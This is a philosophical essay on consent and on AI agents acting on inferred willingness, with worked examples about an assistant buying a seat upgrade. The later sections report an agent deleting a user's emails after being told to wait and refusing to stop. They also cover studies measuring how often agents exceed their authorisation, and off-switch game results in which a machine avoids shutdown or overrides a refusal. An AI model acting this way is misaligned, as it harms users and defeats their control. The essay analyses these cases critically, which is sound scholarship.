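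Few people have deep commitments about legroom, so if Nina complains about the upgrade, she will probably say that it was her money and her decision. That is a complaint about sovereignty. It is easy to predict that she would have said yes if asked, but that doesn't answer her complaint.

Predictions are more useful when nobody can ask. Enoch credits Dougherty with the example of gently touching a sleeping train passenger at the last stop, on the plausible assumption that he would want to be woken. Nobody can ask him first without waking him. In Nina's case, asking is possible because she has her phone with her.

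### The duty to check

Ichikawa gives a case in which someone consents but the other person can't be sure she has. A man asks a friend whether he can use her back yard while she is away, because he wants to meet a few people outdoors. She nods and says "sure, that's fine, please enjoy it", but a passing train drowns out her words, and she hurries off to catch her own train. He can see that she probably said yes, but she might have said that only he could use the yard, or that he couldn't use it tomorrow.

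On Ichikawa's view, she consented, and he has a duty to check that she did. If he invites his friends over without checking, he doesn't violate her property rights, but he still wrongs her by being careless about them. The case separates whether someone has consented from whether the other person has done enough to find out, and defenders of the mental-state view need the same distinction. It doesn't show that consent can be silent, because the friend said yes out loud.

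Ichikawa's target is the account in Dougherty's book, which combines the two. On that account, an act falls within the scope of someone's consent only if three conditions hold:

- She has given consent and hasn't revoked it.
- The reliable evidence available to the other person sufficiently supports the view that she means it to cover this act.
- The evidence he would have after making proper inquiries supports that view too.

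Suppose a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor can't tell whether she means to include a biopsy. On Dougherty's account, her consent doesn't yet cover the biopsy. If the doctor later learns more about how she speaks and concludes that she did mean to include it, her consent then covers it, even though she has done nothing more. Ichikawa finds this strange, because the doctor seems to create the consent by investigating it.

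Another of Ichikawa's examples is a stronger objection to Dougherty's account. Jade, a trans woman, is dancing with Sam, who makes it clear that he wants her to kiss him. She can't rule out that a stranger might object to kissing a trans woman. Ichikawa argues that on Dougherty's account the kiss would fall outside Sam's consent, so Jade would be assaulting him even if he was happy to kiss her. This is a strong reason not to make consent depend on the other person's evidence. But a separate duty to check raises a milder version of the same problem. The duty can't cover every objection someone might conceivably have, so its defenders still have to explain why Jade needn't question Sam about his prejudices before she kisses him.

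Before the book, Dougherty treated the duty to check as separate from consent. *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* (Dougherty 2018) proposes a Duty of Due Diligence: someone who needs another person's consent must either refrain from the act or adequately investigate whether she has decided that she is willing. This duty is owed to her, whereas any duty to find out whether people are damaging the Great Barrier Reef may be owed to nobody in particular. Dougherty suggests that going ahead without investigating is disrespectful because it treats the act as something one is prepared to do without her consent.

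He deliberately makes the duty acceptable to both sides, but it especially helps defenders of the mental-state view. They can say that Sid wronged Sara by failing to find out whether she was willing, without denying that she consented. The duty also weakens one argument for making consent public, that people need to know whether they have it. If they already have to investigate, they will usually know.

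Dougherty's duty to investigate adequately is close to Keiser's duty not to take unjustified risks, but a person can fulfil Dougherty's duty without any signal from the consenter. In one example, Anya emails Brittney to ask if she can borrow her car. Brittney silently decides to allow it, but Camila sneaks onto Brittney's account and writes back to say yes. Like Paul when Ruth's brother misled him, Anya has good evidence of a decision that the owner has made but not expressed, so she has investigated adequately.

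How much someone has to investigate depends on what is at stake and how much trouble it is to find out. For borrowing a car, Dougherty thinks email's convenience outweighs its slight unreliability, and that requiring Anya to visit Brittney at work would be excessive. Sex requires much better evidence, which normally means clear behaviour by the partner. Dougherty agrees with the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that a third person's word is not good enough. If checking further would be no trouble, one has to do it.

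He is less sure about some long-term couples. Two spouses might agree that either will object to sex if unwilling. If they trust each other and the silent spouse is confident and assertive, the other may know that silence means willingness. Ferzan warns in the University of Oxford interview that people often design rules with strangers in a bar in mind and forget that the same rules apply to couples who have been together for years. She doesn't think it is enough to trust that nobody will prosecute those couples.

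Dougherty drafts an offence of "sexual activity without due care" for university codes, which would suit Hurd's reckless man.

### A threshold for the seat upgrade

Dougherty leaves "adequately investigated" vague on purpose, but some simple arithmetic can show how the stakes and the trouble of asking fit together. In Nina's case, let

- *p* be the chance that she has already chosen to allow the purchase,
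- *w* be the moral cost of buying the seat if she hasn't, and
- *c* be the cost of asking her, which is mainly the interruption to her meeting.

If the assistant buys the seat without asking, the expected moral loss is (1 − *p*)*w*. If it asks, gets a true answer and acts on it, the loss is *c*. So buying without asking is better only when (1 − *p*)*w* < *c*, that is, when *p* > 1 − *c*/*w*.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *c* to *w*, so the units don't matter. Suppose the interruption does 1 unit of harm. If the airline will refund the seat, a mistake might do 5 units, and *p* must exceed 0.8. If there is no refund and the charge would leave Nina unable to pay a bill, a mistake might do 100 units, and *p* must exceed 0.99. The 81% chance that her standing rule covers the seat would be just enough in the first case but far too low in the second.

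It matters who would be burdened by asking. The message would interrupt Nina, so it makes sense to weigh the interruption against the risk to her. In one of Dougherty's examples, a person doesn't ask a partner about sex for fear of seeming inexperienced. That burden falls on the person who wants to go ahead, so it shouldn't do much to lower the standard of evidence.

Someone who thinks consent requires an outward act can add a fixed penalty, *d*, for buying when Nina has expressed nothing, whether or not she is willing. Buying without asking is then better only when (1 − *p*)*w* + *d* is less than *c*.

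| | *p* must exceed, with no fixed cost | *p* must exceed, if *d* = 0.5 | If *d* = 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable seat (*w* = 5, *c* = 1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | Always ask |
| No refund, and money is tight (*w* = 100, *c* = 1) | 0.99 | 0.995 | Always ask |

If *d* is at least as large as *c*, no amount of certainty is enough. Even when *p* is 1, so that Nina has definitely chosen to allow the purchase, going ahead still incurs *d*, and asking is no worse. This can happen even when *d* is small. Dougherty thinks Sid wrongs Sara only slightly, but asking her would have caused him only some awkwardness, so he should still have asked. If Nina had told the assistant that anything under $50 was fine, she would have expressed her choice and *d* would not apply.

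In the formula, *p* must be the probability that Nina has already decided to let her assistant buy the upgrade, not the probability that she would accept it if asked. Imagine 1,000 passengers with records like hers. If asked, 990 would accept, but only ten have seen the offer and decided to let their assistants buy it. The chance of a yes if asked is 0.99, while *p* is 0.01. Even for a refundable seat, buying without asking has an expected cost of 4.95, and asking costs 1. Besides revealing what Nina thinks, asking would make her decide, so it would very probably turn her disposition into a choice.

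Someone who agrees with Enoch that dispositions can matter might object that the formula treats all mistakes alike, when it seems worse to buy a seat Nina would have refused than one she would have accepted but hadn't thought about. The formula can allow for this if the cost stays at 5 when she would have refused and is lower when she would have accepted. With the same probabilities, buying without asking becomes the better option only if the lower figure is below about 0.97, roughly a fifth of the cost of buying a seat she would have refused. People who care a lot about having the final say over their money would put it higher.

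The threshold illustrates when the purchase would be culpable. Whether it violates Nina's rights depends, on the mental-state view, only on what she has chosen. An act that passes a threshold of 0.99 still has up to a one in a hundred chance of wronging someone, which is why Bolinger's conscientious surgeon would not be fully reassured.

### How well people and models guess

Research on sexual consent suggests that passive behaviour is a poor guide to what someone has decided. In 1999 Susan Hickman and Charlene Muehlenhard reported that American college students most often showed their consent by not resisting. But frightened people often don't resist either, so this finding gives little support to Sid's guess about Sara. To take invented figures, suppose that 90 out of 100 people in Sara's position are willing, and that 60 of those 90 and five of the ten unwilling people stay passive. Then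 about one in 13 of the passive people is unwilling, compared with one in ten of the whole group. Passivity can therefore be common among willing people and still be weak evidence of willingness.

Researchers have also had trouble measuring willingness itself. In a 1988 survey of 610 women at an American university, Muehlenhard and Lisa Hollabaugh found that 39% said they had at least once refused sex that they fully intended to have. Ten years later, Muehlenhard and Carie Rodgers asked students to describe such occasions in their own words. Many described times when they had wanted sex but decided against it, and had meant their refusal. These students had confused wanting sex with intending to have it, so the earlier figure was probably too high.

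Relatives who make decisions for patients are a useful comparison because they usually know the patient well. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations, and their relatives or other representatives tried to predict the answers. Across more than 19,000 pairs of answers, the predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or when the two had discussed treatment beforehand.

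A guess that is right 68% of the time is good enough only when a mistake would be at most about three times as bad as the burden of asking. Relatives normally have to guess because the patient can't answer, so their guess may still be the best evidence there is, but it would be a bad reason not to ask a patient who was awake.

Language models have done about as well on some tests. In late 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it predict each person's answers to a standard social survey. It got about 69% right. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81% of their own earlier answers. So even a perfect record of someone's answers from two weeks ago can be an unreliable guide to how she would answer today.

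A larger set of tests in 2025 was less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of people in a national American panel, using a language model and detailed information about each person. Across 19 studies, the average correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people was only about 0.2. Extra personal information helped predict how people differed from one another but did little to improve predictions of their exact answers. Models have improved quickly, so these results may understate what current ones can do.

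Better predictions of this kind would still mostly be predictions of what people would say if asked. The tests of relatives and models compare a guess with a person's answer to a question, whereas Nina's assistant needs to know whether she has made a choice before anyone asks her. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a design study with 26 people who work on AI products, draws a similar contrast. Recommendation systems typically predict long-term preferences from past purchases and browsing. Detecting that someone is hesitating over a purchase right now is a different task, because such states are hidden and pass quickly. Nina's assistant might infer from a hundred past upgrades that she likes legroom, but it couldn't tell from them that she decided this morning to save the $40.

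## AI systems that act on inferred willingness

An AI system that acts on inferred willingness usually acts impermissibly in both senses of the word. In most cases it has inferred only that its user would agree if asked. If she has chosen nothing and said nothing, she has not consented on any of the main views of consent, so going ahead violates her right. The evidence doesn't justify going ahead either, because it shows only what she would choose. The answer can change if she has made a choice, or if she has said something that doesn't match her choice.

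Philosophers disagree about whether software can owe anyone a duty. If it can't, the duty not to charge Nina's card without her consent falls on whoever runs her assistant, and any complaint she has is against them.

### Four versions of the seat upgrade

Suppose the assistant buys the $40 seat in each of these situations. Its only evidence is Nina's record of past purchases and anything she has said to it.

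- **Private yes.** Nina saw the offer before her meeting and decided that the assistant could buy the seat, but she has told nobody.
- **No choice yet.** She hasn't seen the offer, but she would say yes if the assistant asked.
- **Insincere no.** A colleague who disapproves of paid upgrades can see her phone, so she answers the assistant's message with "no". Privately she has decided that it may buy the seat anyway.
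- **Insincere yes.** She taps "yes" to get the message off her screen, although she has decided against the seat.

| | If an inner choice is enough | If an outward act is enough | If both are needed | Does the evidence justify buying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private yes | No violation | Violation | Violation, though a minor one for Dougherty | No |
| No choice yet | Violation | Violation | Violation | No |
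| Insincere no | No violation | Violation | Violation | No |
| Insincere yes | Violation, unless she has forfeited her complaint | No violation | Violation, unless she has forfeited her complaint | Yes, unless something shows that she doesn't mean it |

The assistant has the same records whether Nina has privately said yes or made no choice, so it can't tell the two cases apart. Alexander and Ferzan would say that it violates her right only if she has made no choice, but that it is guessing in both cases. If she had opened the offer, compared the seats and reached the payment page, the assistant might have good grounds for thinking she had decided. Those grounds could justify the purchase on the mental-state view, but not on a view that requires an outward act of consent, unless browsing counts as one.

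On Keiser's account, buying the seat is less wrong when Nina has made no choice. She isn't opposed to the seat, so the assistant doesn't act against her will, but it still takes a risk with her money that a short message would have avoided.

When Nina says no, even those who think she has waived her right agree that the assistant shouldn't buy the seat, because nearly everyone who says no to an offer has decided against it. If she insincerely says yes, the assistant has good reason to buy it. If Renzo is right about forfeiture, she has probably also lost her right to complain about the purchase, because she knew how the assistant would interpret her answer.

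No system has direct access to a person's choices, so a developer can only design one to act as the evidence justifies. A well-designed assistant would therefore obey both Nina's insincere no and her insincere yes, whichever view of consent is correct.

### The off-switch game

One influential way of designing AI systems treats everything a person says and does as evidence of something hidden. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell describe what researchers now call an assistance game. It works as follows:

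1. A person and a machine act in the same world, and both get the same score, which depends on what the person values.
2. Only the person knows what she values. The machine starts with a range of possibilities and a probability for each.
3. The machine revises those probabilities as it observes what she says and does.
4. It picks whichever action has the highest expected score.

The person can also choose her actions partly to teach the machine, so her best strategy in the game may differ from what she would do alone.

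A year later the same four researchers applied the idea to shutting a machine down. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the machine can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, which may be negative, and let E stand for the average over everything the machine thinks possible. Acting at once is worth E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. If the person never makes mistakes, she allows the action only when *U* is positive, so letting her decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. The advantage of deferring to her is therefore

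E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This is positive if the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, and zero otherwise.

Suppose Nina gains 1 unit if the assistant buys the seat and she wants it, and loses 5 units if it buys the seat and she doesn't. If the assistant is 90% sure that she wants it, buying at once is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Asking first is worth 0.9, because she accepts if she wants the seat and loses nothing if she doesn't. The table also covers the case where Nina is distracted and answers wrongly 10% of the time.

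| Chance that she wants the seat | Value of buying at once | Advantage of asking, if she never errs | Advantage of asking, if she errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | −0.10 |

As the assistant becomes more confident, it has less reason to ask. Once it gives its own estimate more weight than her answers, not asking at all leads to a better result by its own calculation.

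Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues recognised this and concluded that designers should keep machines suitably uncertain about what people want. Their approach gives a machine a reason to accept being switched off, whereas a rule added afterwards might conflict with the machine's goal. It also allows for people giving bad orders. In *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and two others showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that works out their preferences can serve them better than one that follows every order literally. They still recommended erring on the side of obedience, because a machine's model of what people care about may be wrong.

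Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) supports that worry with examples in which a programmer's mistake in specifying the possible values removes the machine's reason to obey a shutdown command. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues, covers games in which the machine knows things the person doesn't. In some of these games, the machine avoids shutdown under the best joint strategy even though the person is perfectly rational, and letting the two exchange a limited number of messages can make the machine defer less.

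### If a yes or no has authority of its own

The assistance game resembles the mental-state view because both treat words as evidence. In an assistance game, the machine learns from Nina's "yes" about something already in her mind, and it could have learned the same thing from other good evidence.

Alexander and Ferzan, however, care about a choice, while the assistance game concerns what would be good for a person by her own standards. Nina may value the legroom without having decided to let anyone buy it. A machine that maximises her score would buy it for her even in the "no choice yet" situation.

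Before the distracted Nina refused, the assistant was 99% sure that she wanted the seat, and it knows that she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, 99 refusals come from people who want the seat and answered wrongly, and nine come from people who don't want it. So after she says no, the assistant should still think it about 92% likely that she wants the seat. It calculates that buying is worth 0.5 and not buying is worth nothing, so if it treats her typed "no" only as evidence, it will buy the seat anyway.

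The mental-state view does not support this. Nina may have misjudged what would make her comfortable, but she decided against the seat, and her decision is what counts. Of the four situations, the insincere no is the only one where a defender could say that overruling her refusal violates no right, because there she had really decided to allow the purchase.

A designer can make her answer count for more than evidence of her preferences in two ways. One is to subtract a fixed amount for acting without her permission, as in the threshold formula for the seat upgrade. In the table's last row, an amount above 0.1 would make the assistant ask. But a large enough expected benefit can outweigh any fixed amount. The other is to forbid the assistant from buying after she refuses, whatever it infers about her preferences. This is safer, but she will sometimes miss a seat she would have enjoyed.

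Supporters of assistance games can reasonably reply that what a person values can include how a machine treats her. The score may depend on the machine's own actions as well as their results, so if Nina hates being overruled, a machine that learns this will stop overruling her. This would handle many cases, but it still makes the force of her "no" depend on how much she minds being overruled. An easy-going person would get less say over her own money than a prickly one, although they have the same right to it.

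Giving authority to a "yes" raises different problems. If Nina's "yes" looks like a mistake, the assistant would hold back or ask again. That doesn't violate her right, because permitting the assistant to buy a seat doesn't oblige it to buy one. But if it second-guesses her every time, she has little control over her bookings. As a compromise, Bolinger's rule lets the assistant rely on what she has communicated unless its best evidence undermines it.

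### What developers ask of their agents

The companies that build AI agents want them to read unstated wishes, but tell them to be careful about acting on what they infer. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone intends and prefers.

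OpenAI also limits what a model may do with that understanding. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model should help users reflect, but not "treat its prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision" already made. The passage's example is someone who might later regret sending an angry email. The same principle applies to Nina, whose purchase history supports only a prediction. Mowshowitz also reports that a model should check with the user when it notices an opportunity she might want, which is the assistant's position when it sees the seat.

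OpenAI (2025) had already told its models to consider which actions depend most on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions as appropriate. It also wanted agents to keep to an agreed scope, including what they may spend and when they must stop for approval. But agents can't ask about everything. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* acknowledges that they have to fill in details that instructions leave out, while carefully controlling the effects on the outside world.

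In the 2026 revision, OpenAI let users override the rule on controlling side effects. Mowshowitz regrets this. The change fits the idea of consent when the side effects fall on the user, who can waive her own protection, but less well when they fall on somebody else, whose rights she can't waive.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) asks Claude, the company's AI model, to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Anthropic accepts that waiting for a person can cause significant delays during long tasks, and suggests that Claude find ways to keep working, such as making its choices reversible. It asks for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay. It also tells Claude not to take high-stakes actions that the people Claude works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

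Under that last rule, a disposition to refuse is enough to forbid the agent from acting, even though Nina hasn't refused. It doesn't follow that a disposition to agree is enough to permit it. This asymmetry makes sense on every view of consent, because the agent violates none of Nina's rights by holding back when she would have refused.

*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft published a draft code for its own models in September 2026, and that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

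All three documents describe the companies' aims. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself says its deployed models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### How often agents overstep

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much bigger. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the software apparently lost her instruction to wait when it compressed the mail to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting messages, and when she told it to stop from her phone, it continued until she ran to the computer that hosted it.

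The deletions were impermissible even if Yue was happy to lose every one of those emails, because she had decided that nothing should happen until she approved it, and had said so. Her inner choice and her words agreed, so what the agent did was wrong under all the views of consent.

Her case closely resembles the opening example in a study of how often this happens. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task specified the user's instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions went beyond what the user had authorised. An agent could take those actions, but it could also finish the task without them. The researchers ran four models in three kinds of agent software, at two levels of reasoning effort.

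Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and software to 26.6% for the worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5%) than when they encountered planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They overstepped about as often when the action would do direct harm as when it wouldn't.

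Zhang and colleagues infer that an agent will exceed its authority in one of every five delegated tasks, on average. That estimate is too high for everyday use, because they built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each one. But they counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

Their test also departs from the mental-state view of consent, at least for the purpose of counting, because it ignores a user's private willingness. An agent that archives a thread the user had silently decided to archive still oversteps, much as Paul would lack authority to sell Ruth's car for less than the price she had told him. A defender of the mental-state view can accept the figures as a measure of how often agents act without adequate evidence, but not as a count of violated rights.

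Stating limits explicitly can make AI agents much less likely to exceed them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents harmless jobs such as tidying a folder. One folder contained some rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords, and several agents deleted both. In 76 matched scenarios, one model running in Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped when the request spelled out what the user had agreed to, but overstepped in 17.1% of them when it didn't. The effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger set of scenarios that also varied in other ways, so the first figure probably reflects unusually sensitive cases.

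The software around the model mattered more. In the main test of 500 scenarios, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in a program that asks before continuing, and in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in three more permissive programs. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% of runs in the cautious program and 27.7% in the most permissive one. Asking didn't seem to stop the agents from finishing, since the cautious program had the highest completion rate. However, its overstepping figures leave out runs that timed out.

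Zhang and colleagues found a weaker pattern of the same kind. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The researchers didn't assign agents to ask or not, so part of the gap may come from differences between tasks. They also used a simulated user who always answered consistently and never approved anything out of scope, whereas a real person who receives twenty requests a day may approve them without reading them.

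Neither study counted unnecessary questions, but there is some evidence of how people respond to repeated requests for agreement. In *Anumati*, Kadaboina (2026) describes building a system that made a company's customers accept each new version of its terms. Half of them spent less than about four seconds on the screen. This matters especially for the mental-state view, because if Nina taps "yes" without taking in what she is agreeing to, she may have made no choice about it, and the assistant would have evidence of a decision she never made. Asking for many confirmations could therefore make an agent look better behaved without better protecting its user's rights.

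### Writing consent into software

Some researchers want agents to represent consent explicitly, so that software can check it before acting. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, starts from the philosophical dispute. He thinks the mental account fails to explain how an inner act could give anyone permission without communication, and that the communicative account has trouble with mistakes in communicating. He therefore combines them, using three standards that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas applied to communication:

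- **Objective.** Consent is something others can observe, and the person gives it freely.
- **Subjective.** The person is mentally fit, pays attention, intends to consent and has true beliefs about what she is agreeing to.
- **Practical.** The rules of the community allow the consent, and the other party has not misled or dominated her.

Singh requires consent to be observable, so a private yes doesn't count. An insincere yes doesn't count either, because it lacks the required intention. This puts him close to Dougherty and Manson. His proposal is a research agenda, and he doesn't explain how an agent would test whether somebody had paid attention. In his main example, Alice asks her agent to post a group photograph, and the agent needs the consent of the friends in it as well as hers. The example is useful because it involves other people, whose consent the agent can't establish from a good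 model of what Alice wants.

Kadaboina addresses a different problem, with a proposal much closer to working software. When one agent uses another's services, it accepts terms on behalf of the person it works for, and American law can bind that person even if she doesn't know. He proposes three kinds of record. A service publishes its policy as a numbered list of clauses. The calling agent records whether it understands and accepts each clause. Before each action, the agent also records which clause applies, whether the action is allowed, and why. He used a standard checking tool to verify that, in his model, an agent can't use a service without first recording its acceptance.

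He contrasts proof of acceptance, which shows that someone agreed, with proof of adherence, which is meant to show that an agent considered the relevant rule each time it acted. But an agent's stated reasons are its own account of what it did and may be inaccurate. If consent is a mental state, these records are at best evidence of it. Even if an outward act is enough for consent, an agent's log entry is not an act by the person it represents unless she gave it the power to agree for her.

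The written contracts that Zhang and her colleagues used in their tests are simpler than either proposal. They specify what the user asked for and what she did not authorise, without referring to anyone's state of mind. This makes them easy to check, but it also means they can't show whether an authorisation was sincere. A practical system would probably need all three kinds of information: whose permission an action requires, what that person has permitted, and whether the agent consulted the permission before acting.

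### Who is to blame for a machine's guess

Defenders of the mental-state view rely on culpability to deal with people who guess recklessly, like the man in Hurd's example. If the one guessing is an AI system, that safeguard may fail:

1. If a person is privately willing, an agent that goes ahead on a reckless guess does not wrong her.
2. The only objection to the guess is then that whoever made it is culpable.
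3. An AI system can't be culpable.
4. So unless some human being is culpable, there is no objection to the guess.

Some defenders would reject the second step because they think disrespect can wrong a willing person. That reply is little help with AI systems, because Ferzan describes disrespect as involving not caring whether someone agrees, and it is unclear whether software can care or fail to care about anything.

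The third step is uncertain. When Yue asked OpenClaw whether it remembered her instruction, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it." A model can produce that sentence without being responsible for anything. Future systems may have beliefs and aims in the sense blame requires. But blaming the agent wouldn't restore Yue's emails or change how the next version behaved, so it is more useful to ask whether people can be blamed instead.

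Usually they can, because people decide how an agent infers willingness. Suppose a travel company's assistants buy refundable seats for a million customers, relying on evidence that each would agree if asked. As in the earlier example of 1,000 passengers, only 1% have decided to let their assistants buy. The company wrongs the other 990,000. On the mental-state view, it does not wrong the 10,000 who had privately decided, but it is just as culpable towards them, because it relied on the wrong kind of evidence for everyone.

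Suppose a more careful company buys a seat for a customer only when it is 99% likely that the customer has already chosen to allow it. About 10,000 of its million customers will still pay for seats they never agreed to. The company knows this in advance, but it doesn't know which customers they will be. If a mistake is easy to reverse and asking would have been a greater nuisance, the company may not be culpable at all, but it still owes those customers their money back.

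The law of attempts, which Hurd applies to the reckless man, fits neither company well, because a developer may never have heard of Nina and has no particular intentions towards her. Dougherty's duty to investigate adequately fits better, because a company can breach it by designing a system that doesn't check. Defenders of the mental-state view can accept this duty too.

It can still be hard to say which people are responsible, because a single agent may combine one company's model with another's software, outside tools and the user's own data. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, which reports on a three-day workshop in Valencia where 30 experts discussed the problem, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that someone can oversee an agent effectively only if she has the power to intervene, enough information to understand what is happening, the authority to act and a procedure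 to follow.

These conditions are also a reasonable guide to blame. A developer who knows from testing that an agent often exceeds its instructions, and releases it without safeguards or a warning, meets them all. A business that uses the agent to handle its customers' money can usually set spending limits and decide when it must ask for approval. Users often have less power. Yue had told her agent to wait and had no working way to stop it from her phone, though she had given an experimental agent access to her real inbox, a decision she called a "rookie mistake". Users are more to blame when other people bear the risk, as when Alice lets her agent post her friends' photograph without asking them.

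Sometimes nobody will be culpable. An agent may fail in a way that nobody involved could have foreseen, even though the developer tested it well, the business set sensible limits, and the user gave clear instructions. If it acts against someone's will, she has been wronged, and the law can compensate her without finding anyone at fault. Jenkins and colleagues note that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product for no-fault liability.

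If she happened to be willing, then on the mental-state view there was no wrong and no one is to blame. This is the case the argument presents as a concern. Its conclusion is correct here, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because what happened was what she had decided to allow, and everyone involved took proper care. There is still a strong reason to repair the agent, because the next person may not be willing, and a developer who learns of the fault and doesn't fix it is culpable from then on.

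Views that require an outward act have a practical advantage, because an investigator can often tell from an agent's logs that it acted without permission. On the mental-state view, a company could answer Nina's complaint by arguing that she had privately wanted the seat, and offer its own prediction as proof. The prediction would show at most that she would have agreed. Even if she had decided to allow the purchase, the company would still have to explain why its assistant went ahead without evidence of that decision when it could have sent her a message.

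## How far the view licenses reading minds

The company in that dispute has only a prediction to offer. Suppose instead that its assistant could tell, as surely as if Nina had said so, that she has already decided to let it buy the seat. On the mental-state view, her decision has removed the duty not to charge her card, and the evidence is too good for anyone to call the purchase reckless. A message would only interrupt her meeting. The same reasoning applies to anyone who wants to use what belongs to someone else:

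1. A person's decision releases others from their duties to her, whether or not she expresses it.
2. Her words matter only as evidence of the decision.
3. Other evidence could be as good as her words, or better.
4. So anyone who has that evidence has no need to ask her.

The third step is plausible. People sometimes say yes out of politeness or fear, and a device that detected what Ruth had decided would protect her better than her polite "of course, take it". It would also help the paralysed patient in Hurd's example, whose decisions nobody can otherwise discover. Renzo's imaginary light, which comes on whenever someone waives a claim in her mind, is a device of this kind.

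But the argument is about someone who already has the evidence, and it leaves out how he got it. Suppose Ruth writes in her diary that Paul may have her car. Paul picks the lock of her desk, reads the entry and drives to the airport. If the mental-state view is right, he doesn't violate her right over the car, but he does violate her right over the diary, because she never decided to let him read it. Ruth can give permission to act without giving permission to find out, or the reverse.

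So the view doesn't by itself license mind-reading. Whether Paul may find out what Ruth has decided depends on what she has a right to keep from him, and on whether he can violate that right just by drawing conclusions.

### Inferring what someone hasn't disclosed

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in Britain and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user if someone seemed to be in distress. The charity didn't tell the people it monitored or ask their permission. It reasoned that their tweets were public, so privacy was not an issue. Many people disagreed, and the charity withdrew the app nine days after the launch.

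Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, argue that the charity misunderstood what people give up when they make something public. They think people can waive a right only intentionally, so someone who publishes one fact keeps her right over other facts that she didn't realise it revealed. They imagine an actress, Annabel, who posts her genetic code online to encourage donations to research. A scientist works out from it that she has a rare disorder, which she has tried to keep secret, and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson hold that he violates her right to privacy. They disagree with the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who thought people could waive their privacy by accident, for example by leaving a picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it.

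Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite position, that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything he likes from it. In one of his examples, Jones keeps telling his neighbour Tim about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, trains a model on public data and learns that owners of that truck very probably vote Republican. Jones would rather Tim didn't know how he votes. But Jones chose to talk about the truck, and Tim obtained the rest of his data legitimately, so Mainz sees no privacy violation.

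This debate depends partly on what consent is. Mainz points out that if consent is an act of communication, people can waive rights unintentionally. Defenders of the mental-state view can't use that reply. On their view, Annabel keeps her privacy about the disorder because she never decided to give it up. In this case, the mental-state view protects people from inference better than a view that requires only an outward act.

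Rumbold and Wilson accept that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and deduced her condition from her stories, he would infringe her right even if he told nobody. Mainz also thinks this leads to absurd duties. If Tim knew he couldn't help drawing the conclusion, he would have some obligation to put his fingers in his ears when Jones mentioned the truck. Rumbold and Wilson can answer that a duty lapses when nobody could fulfil it. They give the example of a friend who claims to have trained as a chef, but whose cooking makes it obvious that he didn't. Even so, it is hard to believe that people have a right against everything a perceptive acquaintance might work out.

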